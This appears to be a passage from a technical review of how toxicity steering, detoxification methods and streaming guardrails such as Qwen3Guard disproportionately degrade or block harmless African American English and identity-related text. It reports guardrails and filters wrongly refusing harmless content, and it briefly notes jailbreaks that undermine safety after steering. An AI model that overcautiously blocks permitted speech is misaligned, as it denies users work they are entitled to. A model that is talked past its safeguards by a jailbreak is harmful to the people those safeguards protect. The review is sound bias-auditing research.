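DExperts raised perplexity by 12.87 points after AAE prompts and by 7.15 after reference prompts, but the proportional rise was smaller for AAE (21% against 27%, or 0.19 against 0.24 on a logarithmic scale). By this proportional measure, DExperts did no extra damage to replies to AAE. It also made them much less toxic, at least according to Perspective.

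But this is output perplexity, not excess loss. Garbled replies raise output perplexity while replies in reference English lower it, so a method that produced both could appear to have no effect. The DAPT row suggests this is a real problem. DAPT's replies to AAE were more predictable than plain GPT-2's, yet in Xu and colleagues' study DAPT almost tripled the perplexity of human-written AAE tweets. Differences in model size and nontoxic text between the two studies may explain some of the conflict. A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned model answered AAE in more standard English.

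The UDDIA results are just as ambiguous. Adding the debiasing term raised perplexity after AAE prompts from 28.22 to 47.00, which could mean that the replies got worse or that they kept more of the dialect. For race, the term relies on lists of words such as "African" and first names such as "Lakisha" and "Ellen", so there is no obvious way for it to preserve AAE grammar.

UDDIA without the debiasing term was also slower after AAE prompts, taking 1.12 seconds per token compared with 0.74 after reference prompts. This was probably because more replies to AAE prompts failed the perplexity check and had to start again. An AAE speaker would wait about 50% longer for a reply of the same length.

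Xu and colleagues had GeDi score tweets by AAE speakers and their reference versions, but the same experiment is missing for DExperts. It would probably need a lower steering strength than usual. On WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles, Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 22.79 for GPT-2 Large and 45,707 with DExperts. Like GeDi, DExperts can write readable text at a setting where it predicts other people's text very badly. Because that setting raises perplexity about 2,000-fold even on encyclopedia prose, a comparison between dialects there would be weak evidence about milder steering.

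### The 2026 replication

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the DExperts experiment on GPT-2 Small with the original expert and anti-expert. They lowered α from 2 to 1.5 because the text was repetitive. Perspective scored 4.2% of continuations as toxic before steering and none with DExperts. In a further test with prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that express prejudice against 13 minority groups without using slurs, 98.5% of continuations counted as safe.

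The replication supports the claim that DExperts lowers Perspective scores. Surana and colleagues mention Perspective's false positives on AAE as a limitation, but they did not test AAE prompts. They also did not report perplexity or human ratings, so the continuations counted as safe could include nonsense.

They interpret the drop from 100% to 98.5% as a weakness against implicit hate speech, but they had no unsteered results on ToxiGen for comparison. Perspective itself also often misses implicit hate, so the true failure rate could be higher. They also argue that these prompts required more work from the model, because each continuation took 3.2 seconds instead of 2.0. The token limit explains most of that increase. It was 30 for the ToxiGen continuations and 20 for the earlier ones, which by itself would raise the time from 2.0 seconds to 3.0.

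The ToxiGen run could have included a test of identity mentions with little extra work. Its prompts are about minority groups, so counting how many continuations still concerned the group, with and without DExperts, would have shown whether the method made the text safer or just changed the subject.

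## Activation and logit steering on current models

Newer steering methods often work on a model's internal states instead of its token probabilities, and researchers have tested them on open models larger and newer than GPT-2. The simplest form of activation steering adds a fixed direction to these states as the model writes. Developers find that direction by comparing toxic and nontoxic text. If the two sets of text also differ in dialect or topic, steering will change those too.

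### How dialect enters the direction

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers use to predict the next token. Activation steering has four steps:

1. Collect a set of toxic texts and a set of nontoxic texts.
2. Run the model on each text and record the hidden state at a chosen layer, often at the last token.
3. Average the states in each set and subtract the toxic average from the nontoxic average. The result is the direction, v.
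4. During generation, add the direction to the hidden state h at that layer with strength α, so that h becomes h + αv.

Unlike PPLM, activation steering computes its edit once and reuses it for every token, which makes it much cheaper.

Suppose that a hidden state has only two values, one for hostility and one for dialect. Hostile text has a hostility value of 1 and harmless text 0, while AAE has a dialect value of 1 and reference English 0. Half of the toxic texts are in AAE, but only a tenth of the nontoxic ones are. The averages are then (1, 0.5) for the toxic set and (0, 0.1) for the nontoxic set, so

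v = (0, 0.1) − (1, 0.5) = (−1, −0.4)

The −1 lowers hostility, as intended. The −0.4 pushes all text away from AAE, even if every toxicity label is correct.

To see what this does to fluency, suppose that the next word must be "ain't" or "isn't", and that the log odds of "ain't" are 4d − 2, where d is the dialect value. The table follows two harmless texts, one in AAE that continues with "ain't" and one in reference English that continues with "isn't":

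| α | State of the AAE text | Probability of "ain't" | State of the reference text | Probability of "isn't" | Excess loss on AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 88% | (0, 0) | 88% | 0 |
| 1 | (−1, 0.6) | 60% | (−1, −0.4) | 97% | 0.49 |
| 2 | (−2, 0.2) | 23% | (−2, −0.8) | 99% | 1.46 |

Steering shifts the African American English (AAE) text and the reference text by the same amount, but the model gets worse at predicting the AAE text and slightly better at predicting the reference text. Doubling the steering strength triples the excess loss on the AAE text. The same pattern appears for topic when the dialect value is replaced with one for mentions of gay people.

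If AAE were equally common in both sets, the dialect values would cancel and v would be (−1, 0). Developers can pair each toxic sentence with a nontoxic rewrite to keep the topic constant, but rewriting can also remove dialect. If half of the toxic sentences are in AAE and all the rewrites are in reference English, v is (−1, −0.5), which is worse for AAE than the unpaired sets.

Balanced sets may not be enough in a real model, because its hidden states don't represent hostility and dialect separately. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) warn in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that toxic directions can mix toxicity with sentiment, intensity and identity. Steering the model away from toxicity would then also steer it away from the identity.

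### Steering neurons and attention heads

An earlier method weakens individual neurons instead of adding a direction. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, ran models on 500 toxic and 2,000 nontoxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset and measured how well each neuron told them apart. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the neuron responds more strongly to a random toxic comment than to a random nontoxic one. For every neuron that does better than chance (0.5), their method, AURA, multiplies the output by

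1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 therefore loses half of its output, and one that separates the comments perfectly falls silent.

If a neuron is simply on or off, AURA cuts its output by the difference between how often it is on for toxic comments and for nontoxic ones. A neuron that is on for 30% of toxic comments and 10% of nontoxic ones loses 20% of its output. One that responded only to the word "gay" would lose about 3%, given the word frequencies that Dixon and colleagues found in Wikipedia comments. AURA should therefore have little effect on a neuron tied to one rare identity word, and more on a neuron that responds to something common in toxic comments, such as informal spelling or any mention of a minority group.

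On Mistral-7B, AURA cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.24 to 6.96. This perplexity increase equals a rise in loss of 0.11 nats (natural-log units) per token. Across the models tested, AURA raised perplexity on toxic comments by a median of 193 points.

Suau and colleagues measured how well the altered model predicts text that people wrote, which is needed to calculate excess loss. But the only nontoxic text in their main results is from Wikipedia, with no separate figures for AAE or harmless identity mentions. One of their categories of toxic comments is "identity hate", but without harmless identity text for comparison, a rise in perplexity on those comments could come from the hostility or from the identity words.

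*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. It chooses heads by estimating how far each one is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, correcting for things that affect many heads at once, such as topic and style. The correction affects only the choice of heads. The direction it adds to those heads is still a plain difference between averages, so it can include differences in topic or dialect.

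The steering direction is computed from pairs of toxic and nontoxic sentences. In ParaDetox, one of the datasets used, a person wrote the nontoxic sentence by rewriting the toxic one. Topic should mostly cancel out in such pairs, but any dialect features that the rewriter removed become part of the direction.

With Llama 3 8B on ParaDetox, the average toxicity score fell from 0.475 to 0.364 and output perplexity barely rose, from 13.00 to 13.44. Stronger steering can be much more damaging:

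| Model and heads steered | α | Toxicity | Output perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.323 | 13.97 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, 72 heads | 10 | 0.011 | 29.88 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 2 | 0.289 | 9.47 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 5 | 0.046 | 71.76 | 0.30 |

(GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a three-point scale.)

Wang and colleagues recommend settings that avoid this collapse on average, but an earlier collapse in AAE alone would hardly change that average, as with DExperts. In a human evaluation of 60 outputs from Llama 3 8B, fluency fell only from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2. The main results have no breakdown by dialect or by the group mentioned, even for the ToxiGen data.

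A variant of the method computes a separate direction for each input from the pairs most similar to it. On the ToxiGen data, this lowered toxicity further, from 0.183 to 0.173, but raised perplexity from 13.02 to 14.76. The variant could also steer more strongly away from AAE if the rewrites removed dialect, because the pairs most similar to an AAE prompt would probably contain more dialect than average.

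### Contrastive logit steering

Other recent methods still change token probabilities by contrasting two sets of predictions, as DExperts does. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, introduce one called SoCD. They fine-tuned a small model on hate speech and used it to steer a larger one away from the words it favours. SoCD sets its own strength at each token. If δ is the distance between the two models' predictions,

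strength = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

A distance of 0.5 gives a strength of 0.29, and a distance of 3 gives 0.58. The strength determines how many tokens SoCD suppresses and how heavily it penalises them.

SoCD's formula treats any disagreement between the models as a sign of toxicity. As with DExperts without its expert, the models could disagree over ordinary informal spelling, and SoCD would then steer harder at that point even if the sentence was harmless.

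Shao and colleagues use SoCD to clean training data, not to steer a chatbot as it answers. The larger model rewrites hateful statements under SoCD, and they then fine-tune other models on the rewritten text. From several rewrites of each statement, they keep the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similar meaning. The score does not directly reward keeping the writer's dialect.

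Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on this text cut its probability of toxicity from 0.54 to 0.18 on prompts about the kinds of group the data covered, such as racial and religious groups. On prompts about disability, which the data did not cover, the probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19. GPT-2 XL's output perplexity rose from 17.53 to 21.45, and the variety of word pairs in its output roughly halved. Llama 2 7B's output perplexity more than doubled, from 7.46 to 18.42.

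These results break down toxicity, but not fluency, by the kind of group mentioned. The rewritten data also had a narrower vocabulary, which the researchers attribute partly to the removal of "non-standard spellings". They consider the rewritten text better, but for someone who writes "finna" or "imma", losing those spellings makes the text less fluent.

*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, steers Llama 3.1 8B as it answers. The method runs the model under two instructions, one to be respectful and one to be hostile, and contrasts the predictions. This contrast uses no labelled comments, but it can still reflect any association the model has between a dialect and hostile speakers.

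The thesis breaks down its results by users' age. Trache compared the toxicity scores of each answer with those of an answer the user had previously accepted. Steering brought the scores 30% closer for users aged 55 to 64, but moved them 4% further away for users aged 18 to 24. The age groups were unbalanced and some were very small, so this is weak evidence of a real difference. The comparison also covers toxicity scores, not fluency, and the thesis doesn't break down results by dialect.

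### Always-on and gated steering

AURA and the fixed directions in CausalDetox are always on, so they affect harmless text as well as abuse. Suau and colleagues suggest that intervening only when a particular behaviour appears might preserve more of a model's abilities. This is gated steering, in which a detector decides when to steer. Harmless text then suffers only when the detector makes a mistake:

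expected cost to a group = rate of false triggers × cost per trigger

Suppose a detector wrongly triggers on 2% of harmless reference English texts and 8% of harmless AAE texts, and each trigger raises the loss by 0.5 nats per token. The expected increase is then 0.01 nats per token for reference English and 0.04 for AAE, a difference of 0.03.

These averages look negligible because steering doesn't affect most texts. When it triggers, the typical token becomes 39% less likely. If triggers are independent, someone who sends 20 messages in AAE has an 81% chance of at least one false trigger, compared with 33% for someone who sends 20 in reference English.

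Gating can also create a gap between groups. If the same steering were always on and raised loss by 0.5 nats for both groups, the gap would be zero. With the gate, the increase is much smaller for both groups, but four times as large for AAE writers as for the other group. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose always-on steering, even though it is worse for both groups.

*Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis, compares the two designs on Llama 3.1 8B. Both use Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, to score the 20 most likely next tokens. The always-on version penalises each token in proportion to its score. The gated version penalises only tokens that score higher than the responses a user has typically accepted.

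| | Prompts affected | Output perplexity | Rise in log perplexity | Rise per affected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 2.05 | 0 | – |
| Always on | 78% | 2.24 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gated | 13% | about 2.15 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

The last two columns are estimates from the reported averages. The gate cut the number of affected prompts to a sixth, but total fluency loss fell only by about half because the loss per trigger was roughly three times as large. Some of these triggers were correct, since the prompts did lead to toxic answers.

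A biased classifier can trigger steering more often and make each penalty larger. In Coroi's gated version, the penalty grows with the square of ln(score / threshold). With a threshold of 0.02, a token that scores 0.04 gets a penalty of 0.48 before further weighting, and one that scores 0.08 gets 1.92. A classifier that scored a harmless AAE word at 0.08 instead of 0.04 would therefore quadruple its penalty.

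A single selected example from Coroi suggests that steering can also improve text about a minority group. When a user asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unsteered answer focused on conquest and terrorism. The steered answer emphasised compassion and tolerance and stayed on the subject. Its "identity attack" score was 0.06, compared with 0.28 for the unsteered answer. Coroi acknowledges that the classifiers are biased against identity-related text but does not measure false triggers by group.

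### Damage that average scores can miss

Good average fluency is weak evidence that steering is harmless on unusual inputs. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests. Fluency and benchmark scores mostly held up, and the models still refused most plainly harmful requests. But when the researchers added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the safety score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the method. The experiment did not involve dialect or toxicity steering.

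In a June 2026 survey, Dan and colleagues conclude that detoxification and linguistic diversity are "in tension" because current techniques can suppress legitimate dialect and identity-related expression. For the claim that detoxification suppresses identity-related language, they cite the 2021 papers by Xu, Welbl, Liu and their colleagues, so the survey shows that the concern persists but adds no new evidence that current methods cause the same harm.

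The most direct test would be to measure perplexity on harmless AAE and harmless identity text with safety steering on and off, but none of these studies reports this among its main results. Their models were also fairly small open ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, rather than the strongest models of 2026. It is therefore unknown whether activation steering repeats the pattern found in GPT-2.

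### Steering towards AAE

The closest evidence comes from an experiment that steered dialect itself. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* took 7,000 pairs of tweets, each with an AAE original and a reference English version, and subtracted the model's average internal state on the reference versions from its average on the originals. Adding the resulting direction pushes a model towards AAE.

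To decide where to add it, they scrambled the AAE words in a sentence with random noise and then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time. They steered the four layers where restoration did most to make the model prefer an AAE continuation. They then tested six models on 2,000 other pairs:

| Model | AAE perplexity | Change | Reference perplexity | Change | Excess loss on AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
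| Phi-4 | 123.9 → 107.4 | −13.3% | 26.7 → 27.9 | +4.5% | −0.19 |
| Gemma-3 | 133.4 → 121.9 | −8.6% | 56.3 → 56.6 | +0.5% | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 142.8 → 133.0 | −6.9% | 28.1 → 28.3 | +0.7% | −0.08 |
| Mistral | 82.8 → 77.3 | −6.6% | 23.3 → 23.9 | +2.6% | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 → 64.1 | −5.3% | 15.5 → 15.7 | +1.3% | −0.07 |
| Phi-3 | 85.8 → 82.8 | −3.5% | 20.6 → 24.6 | +19.4% | −0.21 |

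All six models got better at AAE, with little damage to reference English in five of them. In Phi-3, most of the effect was damage to reference English. Phi-3 has the most negative excess loss, which could be mistaken for the best result for AAE speakers, but its AAE perplexity improved least. Interpreting excess loss therefore requires looking at the change for each group as well.

Three native AAE speakers on the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation the better dialect match in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. They found exaggerated AAE in 35% of the unsteered continuations and 5% of the steered ones. The toxicity steering studies don't include such judgements from AAE speakers.

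The experiment is good evidence that steering along a simple direction in a model's internal states can change how well it handles AAE. Steering the opposite way would presumably make AAE less likely, and the researchers warn that it could amplify bias. A toxicity direction that partly pointed away from AAE could accidentally do the same. The experiment did not test toxicity steering or any other safety steering, but researchers could check for this overlap by measuring the angle between the toxicity and dialect directions in the same model.

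A model's choice between dialects, like its perplexity, should be compared with an unsteered baseline. When the researchers offered each model one AAE and one reference English continuation of an AAE text, the unsteered models chose the AAE one 30% to 44% of the time. Dialect steering raised this to between 50% and 66%. If a model chose AAE 30% of the time after toxicity steering, that would be no change for Mistral but a drop of 14 percentage points for the distilled DeepSeek model.

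## Guardrails that block text as it is generated

A guardrail is a separate classifier that checks prompts or output and can block, stop or replace a response. It doesn't reweight words, so it can't garble a sentence as GeDi can. When it misjudges harmless text, the user gets a refusal or an answer that stops halfway. Users will notice this more easily than a slightly odd word choice, but, as with output filtering, perplexity doesn't measure it at all.

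Older guardrails check only the finished answer. Chatbots usually show text as they write it, so by then the user has already read whatever the guardrail should have blocked. A streaming guardrail checks the text as it appears.

### How Qwen3Guard works

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe a family of open guardrails from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, reads a complete text and writes a verdict. The streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, adds two small classifiers to a language model and works in three steps:

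1. The first classifier labels the user's prompt "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and the developer's software decides whether to go on.
2. As the chatbot writes its answer, the second classifier gives each new token one of the same three labels, based on the prompt and everything written so far.
3. If two tokens in a row are controversial or unsafe, the guardrail flags the answer, and the software can stop it.

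If h is the guardrail's final hidden state at a token, the probabilities of the three labels are

softmax(W₂ · LayerNorm(W₁h))

where W₁ and W₂ are learned weights and LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. Developers can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Strict mode stops more harmless answers.

Training this classifier requires a label for every token. People rarely agree on the exact word at which a text becomes unsafe, so the researchers generated the labels automatically. They took answers already labelled unsafe or controversial, cut each one off after every token in turn, and had several models complete each shortened version. A token marked the start of the unsafe part if Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged at least 85% of the completions and a larger model also classified the text so far as unsafe. Every later token in the answer got the same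 label.

The streaming classifier learns from the judgements of other models, so it can inherit any bias they have against a dialect or an identity. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3Guard may disproportionately flag some demographic, linguistic or cultural groups. To stop it from reacting to irrelevant words, they trained it on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Pairs that differ in dialect might also help, but they don't mention any. Their tests cover many languages but don't compare varieties of English.

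Guardrails also make mistakes because they judge a token before the rest of the sentence exists. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how to overdose", which a guardrail may block at "overdose" even if the text is about preventing overdoses. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 28.4% on average and the largest 11.4%. The researchers then added a check in which a second model predicts the rest of the answer before the guardrail can block it. This check and some further training reduced the smallest version's rate to 7.2%. Almost all of the improvement came from the check, so missing context probably explains most of these errors.

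Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses and found that Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to intervene before that token. They interpret this as a sign that it reacts to single keywords. It could also have correctly predicted unsafe text, since these responses did turn unsafe. If the guardrail reacts to keywords, "gay" or "Muslim" could trigger it as "overdose" does, but neither team reports results for identity words or AAE.

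A guardrail can have the model retry after a false trigger instead of ending the answer. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, a system that deletes the flagged passage and has the model try again, up to five times. On a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts, users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. With this design, a group that sets off more false triggers would get slower answers, and sometimes different ones.

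### How small differences add up

As with gated steering, the harm to a group depends on how often false triggers happen and how much damage each one does. Here a single false trigger can block the rest of the answer, and a long answer has hundreds of tokens that could cause one.

Suppose a guardrail wrongly stops harmless text once per 10,000 tokens in reference English and twice per 10,000 tokens in AAE. If the errors are independent, the chance that it stops an answer of n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate per token:

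| Length of answer | 1 error per 10,000 tokens | 2 errors per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 500 tokens | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 2,000 tokens | 18.1% | 33.0% |

A small difference in per-token accuracy can lead to a much larger difference in how many people have an answer cut off. The guardrail is 99.99% accurate per token for one group and 99.98% for the other. Over twenty answers of 500 tokens each, 63% of people in the first group and 86% in the second would have at least one answer cut off.

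In practice, errors at different tokens aren't independent, because the classifier rereads the same earlier text each time. A dialect feature or topic that misleads it at one token will probably mislead it again at the next. Qwen3Guard's training makes this more likely, because every token after the first unsafe one is also labeled unsafe. Its false flags therefore probably come in runs. If they came in runs of ten, one false flag per 10,000 tokens would mean one run per 100,000 tokens, and the guardrail would stop only 0.5% of 500-token answers.

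Requiring two flagged tokens in a row before stopping an answer also helps less when false flags come in runs. If errors were independent and occurred at the lower rate, this rule would wrongly stop only about one in 200,000 answers of 500 tokens, but a run of ten false flags still triggers a stop.

The same clustering can happen across a person's conversations. Someone who always writes in AAE, or who often asks about being gay, may have answers stopped repeatedly while most users never see it happen, and an average rate would not show this difference.

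### Checking whole sentences

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks text one sentence at a time. It holds each new sentence in a hidden buffer until the sentence is complete, then checks the whole answer so far and shows the user the new sentence only if it passes. The chatbot writes the next sentence during this check, so the user should rarely notice a delay after the first sentence.

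If a 500-token answer has 25 sentences, SentGuard makes 25 decisions where Qwen3Guard-Stream makes 500. Each decision also has more context, since "overdose" arrives together with the rest of its sentence. Yu and colleagues measured how many safe answers each guardrail flagged at any point:

| Test set | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream (largest) |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 15.2% | 15.3% |
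| XSTest | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.5% | 4.0% |

SentGuard caught unsafe answers earlier, but its advantage on safe ones was small and inconsistent. Waiting for a full sentence doesn't seem enough to prevent false triggers. These test sets concentrate on risky subjects, so false triggers should be less frequent in everyday conversation. The figures are not broken down by dialect or identity.

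### Dialect in the safety filters of image generators

The most detailed dialect comparison comes from image generation. In *Not Safe for All* (August 2026), Kim, Choi and Kim tested the filters that screen requests for pictures. They started with 4,616 prompts in reference English, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless. They then used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each one in AAE, Chicano English, Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts.

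They ran three text filters on the prompts: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation tool.

| | Reference English | AAE | Chicano English |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| NSFW-T | 15.58% | 32.37% | 43.75% |
| LatentGuard | 3.79% | 8.08% | 2.83% |
| OpenAI | 0.21% | 0.09% | 0.21% |
| **Harmful prompts caught** | | | |
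| NSFW-T | 71.62% | 88.09% | 76.13% |
| LatentGuard | 37.27% | 52.39% | 45.17% |
| OpenAI | 30.01% | 26.90% | 28.16% |

On average, NSFW-T's toxicity scores were 0.14 higher for harmless prompts worded in AAE than in reference English, and 0.13 higher for harmful ones. A description of an unmade bed, for example, scored 0.07 in reference English and 0.69 in AAE. A control with random typos suggests that unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the increase. The pattern doesn't hold for every dialect. NSFW-T treated Indian English like reference English, and it flagged only 8% of harmless prompts in Jamaican English.

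OpenAI's tool almost never flagged harmless prompts in any dialect. It caught a slightly smaller share of harmful content in AAE, so its small bias leaves people less protected but does not block more of what AAE speakers write. Kim and colleagues also count LatentGuard's higher catch rate on harmful AAE prompts as a failure. The higher rate shows that the filter reacts to wording, but catching more harmful prompts does not seem harmful in itself.

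The researchers also tested two methods that steer the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. PromptGuard adds a learned safety signal to the encoded prompt, while Safe Latent Diffusion steers the image away from harmful content during generation. The researchers measured overcorrection by counting how often steering made images for harmless prompts match the request much less well. Under PromptGuard, this happened with 20% of reference English prompts, 44% of AAE prompts and 50% of Chicano English prompts. Under Safe Latent Diffusion, the rate was below 1% for every dialect.

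Steering inside the generator was therefore fairly even, except that Safe Latent Diffusion removed harmful content more often for harmful prompts in Jamaican English than for those in reference English. The match score is a rough measure, because a change of style or layout can also lower it.

### Balanced training

Kim and colleagues then trained new classifiers of the same type as NSFW-T on their own prompts. They kept the amount of training data fixed, varied the share in reference English, and repeated each setup ten times. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the false positive rate for a dialect and the rate for reference English:

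| Share of training data in reference English | Gap | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 | 7.35 |
| 99.5% | 5.24 | 6.80 |
| 99% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| One sixth (all six varieties equal) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When dialect data was very scarce (the 99.5% row), the researchers also tried showing the classifier the few dialect prompts more often, so that every variety appeared equally often in each training batch. This lowered the average gap from 5.24 to 3.00, but results varied so much between runs that the improvement could be due to chance.

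The experiment is good evidence that missing dialect data can cause a gap, but the remedy would probably be harder in practice than it looks here. At 99%, the classifiers were almost perfect even though the training set had only about 40 dialect prompts. This may be partly because the harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a safety benchmark, so a classifier could separate them by style. The same model also wrote the dialect versions in both the training and the test data.

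Another advantage was that each dialect prompt took its label from the reference English original, so no rater could mistake AAE for abuse. Adding more AAE comments from real toxicity datasets would also add their raters' mistakes.

The results for the text filters are relevant to chatbots, since a chatbot's guardrail also reads text. However, the prompts were short picture descriptions, and no native speakers checked the translations. The AAE version of the unmade bed prompt has "sittin'" and "da window", which may be closer to a caricature than to how people write. The even results for Safe Latent Diffusion, which works inside the image generator, are much less relevant to chatbots, because steering text can remove the dialect from an answer, whereas a picture has no dialect to remove.

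### Identity mentions in filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at identity mentions at two stages: the filters that decide which web pages a model learns from, and the guardrails that check its conversations. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found the sentences that mention a gender or a regional origin. They then ran four filters and three guardrails on them. The table shows how often each guardrail flagged the sentences, along with one of the filters, a list of sexual words that also helped to clean C4:

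| | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |

These rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary text because they cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged in the same documents, the guardrails flagged between 1.5% and 4.2%.

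The sentences about different groups also differ in content, so the table can't show that the word "transgender" caused the extra flags. Much of the web text in this sample that mentions transgender people or women may be pornography or advertising for it. The list of sexual words, which is matched without regard to context, flagged transgender mentions 1.6 times as often as cisgender ones, the same ratio as Qwen3Guard-Gen. The problem is clearer with mentions of Central Americans. Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 98.7% of them, but 99.3% contained a word from the sexual list.

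Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences to see whether people agreed with the systems. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a drag queen character as a stand-in for the late activist Sylvia Rivera.

The 91.3% figure is not the guardrails' error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students agreed with each other only moderately. The students were also asked about removing a document from a collection, not about whether a chatbot should say something. Still, disagreement this large suggests that the guardrails flag a good deal of text that many people would accept.

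If the bias is real, its effects compound across the two stages. A filter removes harmless text about transgender people from the training data, so the model learns less about them, and a guardrail then blocks some of what it can still generate about them.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the decisions of four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective API with community members' labels on 300 social media posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed use.

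They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, the eight newer systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. Scores were highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, where nearly all were negative and the highest was 0.04. WildGuard, an open guardrail, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful and nearly every derogatory one, so its output depended on the slur's presence rather than on how the writer used it.

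Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse. ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail, improved most after its instructions said that reclaimed language is allowed. Chance and Chang attribute this to lower scores on everything, which would also let more real abuse through. But scores fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so ShieldGemma may have become slightly better at distinguishing the two. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 can't take such instructions, so a platform using them has no quick way to fix this problem.

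The comparison is somewhat unfair because the annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 had only the text. WildGuard is also designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. But a chatbot guardrail usually has no information about who is writing either, so someone who uses the n-word with a chatbot as they would with friends, or asks for help with song lyrics, could run into the same errors.

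### Uneven refusals

Many models also refuse requests without a separate guardrail. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Khorramrouz and Levy tested whether refusals depend on the group a request targets. They turned prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset into 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a request for an essay on why a group shouldn't hold important jobs. They filled in each template with each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

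On average, the models refused most often when the targets were transgender people and least often when they were men or women in general. Among nationalities, they refused most for Mexicans and least for Americans, Canadians and the French. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, with no statistically significant difference between groups (p = 0.087).

Every request in the experiment was harmful, so refusing was the right response and isn't further evidence that models avoid transgender people as a subject. The result means that men have less protection from machine-written abuse, which is unfair in a different way from a fluency cost. It would point to a fluency cost only if the same models also refused more harmless requests about transgender people, which the experiment didn't test.

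A model can also serve AAE speakers worse without refusing their requests. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, gave seven models exam and logic questions in reference English and in a machine-converted AAE version. All seven were less accurate in AAE. GPT-4's score on social science questions fell from 85.3% to 71.1%. The models also explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in AAE. On a readability scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier, Llama 3.1 8B's explanations scored 46.9 for reference English and 58.0 for AAE.

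Simpler language isn't always worse, but an AAE speaker who asks a college-level question and gets a simpler, less accurate answer has been poorly served, even if no guardrail blocked any text.

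## How to audit steering for unequal costs

A team that can turn steering on and off in its own model can measure how much steering harms the model's handling of harmless AAE and identity text, compared with other harmless text. The studies of current models did not measure this. An outsider who sees only a chatbot's replies can do part of the same audit, but can't easily tell whether a gap comes from the steering or from the underlying model.

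### Dialect texts

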